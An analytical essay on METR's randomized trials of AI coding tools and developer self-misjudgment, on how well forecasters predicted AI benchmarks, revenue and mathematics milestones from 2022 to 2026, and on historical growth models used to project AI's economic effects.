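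These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. For example, the one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool might matter a great deal. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks to the over-50-hours group reduced its estimated gain to roughly zero.

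The evidence for the slowdown itself was stronger. METR found a 25% slowdown when it timed tasks from screen recordings, and 24% when it used the developers' reports for the same tasks. Some developers had used a different editor when they worked without AI, but those who used similar editors throughout were also slower with AI. Cheating was rare. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labeled recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it.

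A programmer's feeling of being faster is therefore weak evidence that they are faster. Suppose a programmer would feel faster with probability 0.9 if AI were speeding them up and 0.75 if it were slowing them down. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so the feeling raises a 50% belief in a speedup to only about 55%. Sixteen people are too few to establish the 0.75, but their answers make a much lower figure hard to defend for this kind of work.

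Programmers can run a similar trial on their own tasks with a coin and a stopwatch, but they need a lot of tasks. Even with 246 tasks, the study's confidence interval was wide. With 25 equally varied tasks, it would be about three times as wide, and even a measured time saving of a third would be compatible with no effect.

### How far the 2025 result extends

Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. They studied only sixteen people, who were experts working on code they knew well, where a tool has least to add. METR also asked them to break long jobs into pieces of two hours or less. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), trials with 4,867 developers at three companies found about 26% more completed tasks,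 with the largest gains among novices. Counting completed tasks has the weakness METR was trying to avoid, but a gain is plausible for people who know their code less well.

METR also expected the result to become outdated. In preliminary work, AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these same projects on their own, though they left out tests and documentation. Becker and colleagues wrote that a significant speedup in this setting might come soon. One participant told METR that he would probably not join another such study because he didn't want to do half his work without AI.

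### The follow-up and its missing tasks

That reluctance became the main problem with METR's second experiment, which started in August 2025. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task while the programmer does something else. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

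| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Based on these figures alone, AI could have slowed the returning developers slightly in both trials. Their estimate changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but the first two intervals in the table overlap between +2% and +9%, and both of the later intervals include zero.

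Another reason METR considered the new data unreliable was that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Another finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. Developers who worked on something else while agents ran in the background also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

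An example shows how much the missing tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40. With AI, the whole list takes 60 + 20 = 80 hours, a saving of 20%. But suppose the developer dreads doing those 40 tasks by hand and gives the researchers only the other 60. The coin flip assigns about 30 to each group, every task takes an hour, and the trial shows no saving. That result is correct for the 60 tasks, and adding more tasks chosen in the same way would make it more precise without revealing the 20% saving on the whole list.

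In general,

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

where w is the withheld tasks' share of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI. Nobody knows w for METR's developers. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, and the share of tasks may have been much smaller. Take the 4% saving among the new recruits and assume that AI would have halved the time for the missing tasks. If those tasks made up 10% of the work, the true saving was 8.6%. If they made up 40%, it was 22.4%. The formula also leaves out the developers who refused to join, who may have been gaining the most.

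METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. Based on conversations with participants, it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### How people cited the two trials

Some people presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. A blogger corrected them in *METR’s developer productivity research* (April 2026), pointing out that METR did not trust its own figure.

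The older result also kept circulating. In March, a week after the follow-up came out, Dubach (2026) put the 19% slowdown first among the main points of a post. In July, Sina ran a Chinese news item headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". In August, a research review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), described the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged" in the follow-up, although it had gone from 19% longer to 18% shorter. One blogger recalled in *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* that the first result had been "all over the place", but had only just come across the February update.

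Citing the 2025 trial in 2026 is reasonable if the reader learns which tools and developers it covered. By October, the updated version of Dubach's post, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, gave the trial's date and added that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains. It is a mistake to treat the 19% slowdown as the effect of today's tools. At the rate AISI estimated for security tasks, the length of tasks models could handle would have grown about eightfold in the 14 months after April 2025. Skeptics who relied on the old figure in the summer of 2026 were misled about current tools, much as the developers in the trial had misjudged their own speed.

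The 2025 trial's other finding, that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, will probably go out of date more slowly, because even with better models people can't see how long a task would have taken without AI. But METR has not measured the size of this error again, so nobody can correct a 2026 estimate by subtracting the 2025 error.

### Speed and value

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians on three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

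AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they take on new tasks once AI makes those tasks quick. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours without it. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would not have built the website without AI, and if it is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week has produced no extra value. Value is closer to what an employer cares about, but it is harder to estimate. Both measures concern individual workers, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of AI progress at a whole company.

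The survey also asked people to look back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable then. METR notes that this is close to what the trial's developers believed about their speed, since a 24% cut in time means working about 1.3 times as fast. The survey respondents were different people, many of them in other jobs, and may have been right about themselves, but the trial's developers held a similar belief while AI was slowing them down.

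METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious, or their work may have suited AI less well. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common when researchers relied on perceptions than when they used objective measures.

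### Measurements from 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of software work at 718 large companies up to March 2026, so it did not rely on asking programmers how fast they felt. It compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more code. The number of tasks they completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues have to review new code before a company uses it, and these reviews took longer and led to more revisions. A programmer could therefore be right about writing code much faster but wrong to assume that the company was producing that much more software.

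*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who started using agents in early 2026 completed about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted all four months of the study, so novelty probably doesn't fully explain it. But engineers chose whether to use the agents, and nearly all the problems with counting pull requests apply here. The engineers also already had access to other AI tools, so the 24% is the estimated effect of adding agents to those tools.

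METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. The result applies only to that task, and because both groups had AI, it does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without it.

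## How well forecasters predicted AI progress, 2022 to 2026

METR could detect the programmers' mistake because the programmers had written down how much time they expected AI to save and, afterward, how much they thought it had saved. Forecasts of AI progress allow the same check if they include a number and a date. Otherwise it is easy to forget what people expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Now that AI has done it, he complained, some people insist that nobody ever doubted it, and name a new feat that would change their minds.

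### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then argued with the other group and submitted new forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy.

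By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned advances in AI that participants had considered unlikely. Three of these were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

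| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly each result favors trusting one group over the other about AI. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, enough to turn even odds into 98% confidence that the experts were the better guide. The results are far from independent, since the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If they count as little more than one result, that confidence should be closer to 75%. The experts also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance, so they were only less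 wrong than the other group.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may therefore have come closer on AI partly because they are optimistic about the technologies they study, which would also help explain their larger errors on climate technology.

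The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules. One predicted no change, and the other, trend extrapolation, continued a measured trend at its recent rate. On the whole, individual participants beat neither rule, though they did far better than educated members of the public. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation.

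Taking the median of many forecasts reduces error when some are too high and others too low, but not when nearly all of them err in the same direction, as happened with AI.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of each long-run risk by 2100, so comparing scores so far cannot settle the disagreement between skeptics and people who are worried. A question due in 2030 may be more informative. It is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while experts gave it 9%.

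### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are larger, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which gave median dates of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should also be better at every occupation. Slow adoption by employers should not explain the 69-year gap, because the researchers told respondents in both cases to consider only whether machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

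Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Before answering the question about labor, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to.

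A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines better than humans at every task, respondents given the first wording put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. Combining them requires fitting a curve to each person's three answers and merging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

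Comparisons between surveys that ask the same question are safer. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 to 2060. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it had moved to 2047. Changes in wording cannot explain this larger shift, because even the half of the 2023 respondents whose version of the question produced later dates expected a shorter wait than respondents as a whole had in 2022.

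Mathematics has provided the clearest test of the researchers' forecasts so far. In 2023 they put the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The same project ran another survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results as showing that advanced AI would come "sooner than we thought". But Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median forecast for the mathematics problem was about 2054.

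It took 21 months. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together for 88 hours and proved that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth force pushes it from rest. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at around $10 million, according to the Chinese news report *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (新智元, 2026). The 2023 survey had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, so this proof easily qualified. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, and that dozens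 of other open problems were solved in the same few months.

A forecast with a median of 2054 can still give an event a 5% chance by 2026, and it is not mistaken just because the event happens. But other forecasts made much closer to the event were also low. In 2025 Todd himself gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He found few people who had predicted it. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast Gary Marcus dismissed as fantasy.

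### A survey about the end of 2025

Forecasts for a single year ahead were much more accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025, and 421 responded. They were not representative of the public. AI Digest found them mainly through its own newsletter and social media, most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

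| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: small repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
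| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the seven median forecasts were almost exact, three were clearly too low and two were too high. Respondents had sensible reasons for their overestimate on SWE-Bench. They noted that companies trained their models with this test in mind, and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep middle of the curve. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the score had stopped near 81%.

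Some respondents who guessed low on Cybench, a test of hacking, said the test was hard but did not extrapolate from existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it. A similar mistake may have affected forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for help with biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

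In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner. They disagree about how well benchmarks track the abilities that matter, so we cannot use the accuracy of score forecasts to determine which of them is right.

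### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), states that most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median for 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of the experts said at least 50%.

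Readers noticed that the institute had first reported the average expert's answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress, which was a mistake. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each of its descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress came closest to reality, and 23% was the answer for the rapid one. Rapid progress meant, among other things, AI that could outdo any software engineer and develop new cancer treatments independently.

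A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even though they were sure most panelists would choose something else. A panelist can also choose the closest description without thinking that all of it has come true. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, but people who read the old version in a summary will be misled about what the experts think.

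In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that this was five problems out of fifteen, and that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a handful of extra correct answers can equal several years of expected progress. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be hard to explain by a handful of extra answers.

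Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most people's forecasts barely changed, and 11% of people lowered theirs by more than a point.

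The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Superforecasters had been more skeptical about AI than experts in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 they expected faster progress than experts on these questions.

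The panel expected an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours at the end of 2026, up from one and a half when the survey opened. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed. In earlier rounds of the panel, most people had expected about three hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of five to nine.

He was further off on mathematics. In 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Even in the fast scenario *AI 2027*, the largest company earned less in September 2026 than Anthropic did.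 Todd thinks his own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

### Revenue, jobs and the economy

The cautious forecasters predicted AI's effect on the wider economy well. Todd, who had expected much faster progress than most people, agreed with them in 2025 that employment and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) would show no large effect by now. In October 2026 he wrote that neither had shown one.

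Revenue could beat the forecasts without contradicting this, because it started very small. Annual sales of $100 billion are about a third of 1% of the American economy's yearly output of about $30 trillion, and some of the customers are abroad. Sales could double again without changing national statistics much unless the customers produced far more as a result. AI use at work was also only a little higher than expected. Most of the panel had expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

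It is less clear how much the lack of a large economic effect so far should change forecasts for later years. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to be 2% higher in 2030, which is below the trend but far from a collapse. Both forecasts still have years to run. Suppose a large effect by 2030 would already be visible in late 2026 with probability 0.3, and that if no such effect were coming, statistics would wrongly suggest one with probability 0.05. Seeing no effect in late 2026 would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers a 20% belief in a large effect to about 16%. Someone who expected such effects to start early should lower it further.

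### Why people guessed too low

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. One is that AI capabilities kept improving at the faster rate that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that rate would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

It was reasonable to forecast a value between the two trends, since this limits the error either way if they are equally likely. But a forecaster who does this for ten benchmarks will be too low on all ten if progress follows the faster trend, and those ten misses are mostly evidence of one wrong guess.

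LEAP's time-horizon forecasts show something similar. The median expert forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from 1.5 in late April, which implies a doubling about every seven months. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI had estimated for security tasks, it would reach about 5.2 hours. The two rates are for different tasks, so neither was obviously right. The 1.5-hour starting point was also out of date, because the new Anthropic model had already doubled it.

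Old starting values also affected the revenue forecasts in the 2025 survey. The starting value of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but by December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting value by two or three to allow for a year's growth. Even tripling the December figure would have given only $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8 times. Trend extrapolation gave forecasts that were too low here, although it had been hard to beat in the 2022 tournament.

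Todd's other mistake was to think of benchmark progress in percentage points. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale. A score cannot keep doubling beyond 100%, so the odds of a correct answer are a more convenient measure. Steady progress can mean that these odds grow by the same factor in each period. The table compares a model whose odds triple every six months with a forecast by someone who saw the first six months and expects the same gain in points every six months.

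| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds triple every six months | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% | 83% | 94% |
| Score rises four points every six months | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 26% |

Progress in the first row is steady, but counting points makes it look as if it is speeding up. Near the top of the scale, the same steady progress looks like a slowdown.

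FrontierMath nearly fits this pattern. The score rose from 2% at the start of the 2025 survey to 40.7% at the end of that year, which means the odds grew about 34-fold. They grew another 23-fold over the next nine months, a similar monthly rate. But OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% soon after the survey opened. Measured from 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025 and then grew much faster. So even people who agree to extrapolate on a logarithmic scale can derive very different forecasts from one benchmark, depending on where they start. Using a trend also takes judgment, though others can inspect that judgment more easily.

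### Whether to expect the next forecast to be too low

Part of the record of AI forecasts being too slow comes from how people score them, which is a reason not to treat "AI forecasts are too slow" as a base rate and move every new forecast earlier. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040, and these probabilities are exactly right. By 2026 about ten of the milestones will have happened, all well ahead of their median date. None of the others can count as late until 2040. Anyone who looks only at the settled cases will therefore find that the forecasts were too slow every time.

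The famous mathematics problem is a case of this type, and so is any forecast for the end of 2026 that AI had already exceeded when Todd scored it in October. Those forecasts were too low, but forecasts that were too high could not yet be counted as misses because their deadlines had not passed. The survey about 2025 is fairer in this respect because all its questions ended on the same date. Its median forecasts for benchmarks tended to be only slightly too low.

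Researchers also revised their own forecasts in both directions. Of 18 milestones in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates by 2023. Researchers also expected surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated later than they had in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that many dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but before then researchers had mostly been finding that AI took longer than they expected.

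AI Forecast Ledger, the website behind *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), grades well-known predictions by prominent people. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged only one correct, the gold medal at the Olympiad. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Todd rates company leaders' forecasts more favorably, partly because he scores them differently. He thinks that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months, which he counts as slightly too optimistic. The site would count all but the fastest of those as failures, because it marks each forecast right or wrong at its deadline.

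Adjusting forecasts to expect faster progress is therefore most defensible for questions like those in the forecasters' track record, such as next year's score on a hard mathematics or programming test. Even for these questions, the adjustment may be out of date. Todd says that he corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, and LEAP's members have raised theirs. Adding two years' progress to a forecast that already includes this adjustment corrects for the same error twice.

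Hardly any forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been settled, so there is little track record to correct them with. Sarma and colleagues call the shortage of settled forecasts a basic weakness of the field. Benchmark results cannot make up for it as long as people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predict benchmarks equally well. Any argument that LEAP's median of 2050 is too late has to rest on evidence about what AGI requires. The forecasts that have already come due give no reason to move the predicted dates of large effects on jobs and GDP earlier.

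## Which history to compare AI with: the case of economic growth

Few long-range forecasts of AI have reached their target dates, so people who want to predict its effect on the economy often turn to the history of growth. Their conclusions depend on how far back they look. Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Anyone who sees AI as another such technology will expect growth to stay near 2%. Over the past ten thousand years, though, growth has sped up. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. A forecaster who starts from this longer record has to allow for another acceleration.

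Both are outside views, but they imply very different economies. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, but in less than three years at 30%, a common definition of explosive growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called modes, each with far faster growth than the one before. Economists have estimated output directly only for the last century or two, so for earlier times he relied on population estimates and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence.

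To join an old mode to a new one, he used a formula that economists usually apply to goods that can partly replace each other:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and each grows at its own constant rate. The parameter a controls how abrupt the change is. When a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. A larger value makes the faster mode take over suddenly, and a value close to zero makes the change very gradual. Hanson looked for the values that best fitted the data.

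| Mode | Became the larger part | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date of 2020 looks odd because industry began to spread long before then. In the best fit, farming replaced hunting abruptly (a = 2.4), but industry built on farming very gradually (a = 0.094). When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, world output was doubling about every 15 years, which he took to mean that the economy was still partway through the change to industry.

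Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson also tried to estimate when the next mode would begin by assuming that the economy would grow about as much in the industrial mode as in earlier ones. One way of counting gave 1976 or 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

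The main objection is that Hanson had so few cases. The table contains two jumps, and he could add a third only by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode. With so little data, the answer depends heavily on the formula. He also tried a sum of four steadily growing terms, which fitted history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In another version of the abstract, he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a very fast new mode.

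He tested both formulas on data from before 1900. The sum of four terms predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The formula he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth. Since then, it has overestimated growth. With the values in the table, output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19.

### Roodman's accelerating growth

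David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2020 that has no separate modes. In his model growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ

where s and B are constants that he estimated from data since 10,000 BCE. If B were zero, the economy would grow at a constant rate. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. After a doubling that took 20 years, the next would take less than 14, the one after that about nine, and so on. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years.

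The model therefore predicts infinite output at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and simulated thousands of possible histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years.

Roodman did not expect this to happen, but he thought the tendency to accelerate deserved attention because standard economic models also produce it once technology depends on investment. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. Tripling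 every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, so growth has accelerated from fourfold to ninefold per generation.

Output can't be infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether it already has. Roodman's own checks suggest that it may have. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, so the model did not predict the industrial revolution well. All four of his data points since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. The projection of infinite output in 2047 also implies that output should double between 2019 and about 2028, which would take growth of roughly 8% a year. Growth during the previous doubling averaged less than 4% a year.

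An earlier forecast of this type failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose.

That failure helps explain why people apply these models to AI. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, argues that AI could restore the loop. If machines can do nearly all the work that people do, an economy can use its output to build more machines,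 which produce more output. The report adds that even someone who distrusts every detailed model should give explosive growth some chance, because growth has sped up before and nobody fully understands why.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such results are very sensitive to one assumption. Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to the number of machines raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and growth can continue at the same rate forever. If it is 0.9, doubling the machines raises output by only 87%, and growth eventually slows. If it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Data on past growth cannot settle what this power would be, because no economy has had machines that could replace workers in general.

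The early data are also poor. Roodman quotes two historians of population who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth has clearly been fastest in the last two hundred years, but that this could be the result of continuous acceleration or of a new mode of growth. Growth could jump again under either account, but neither is precise enough to predict when.

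### What economists and other forecasters expect

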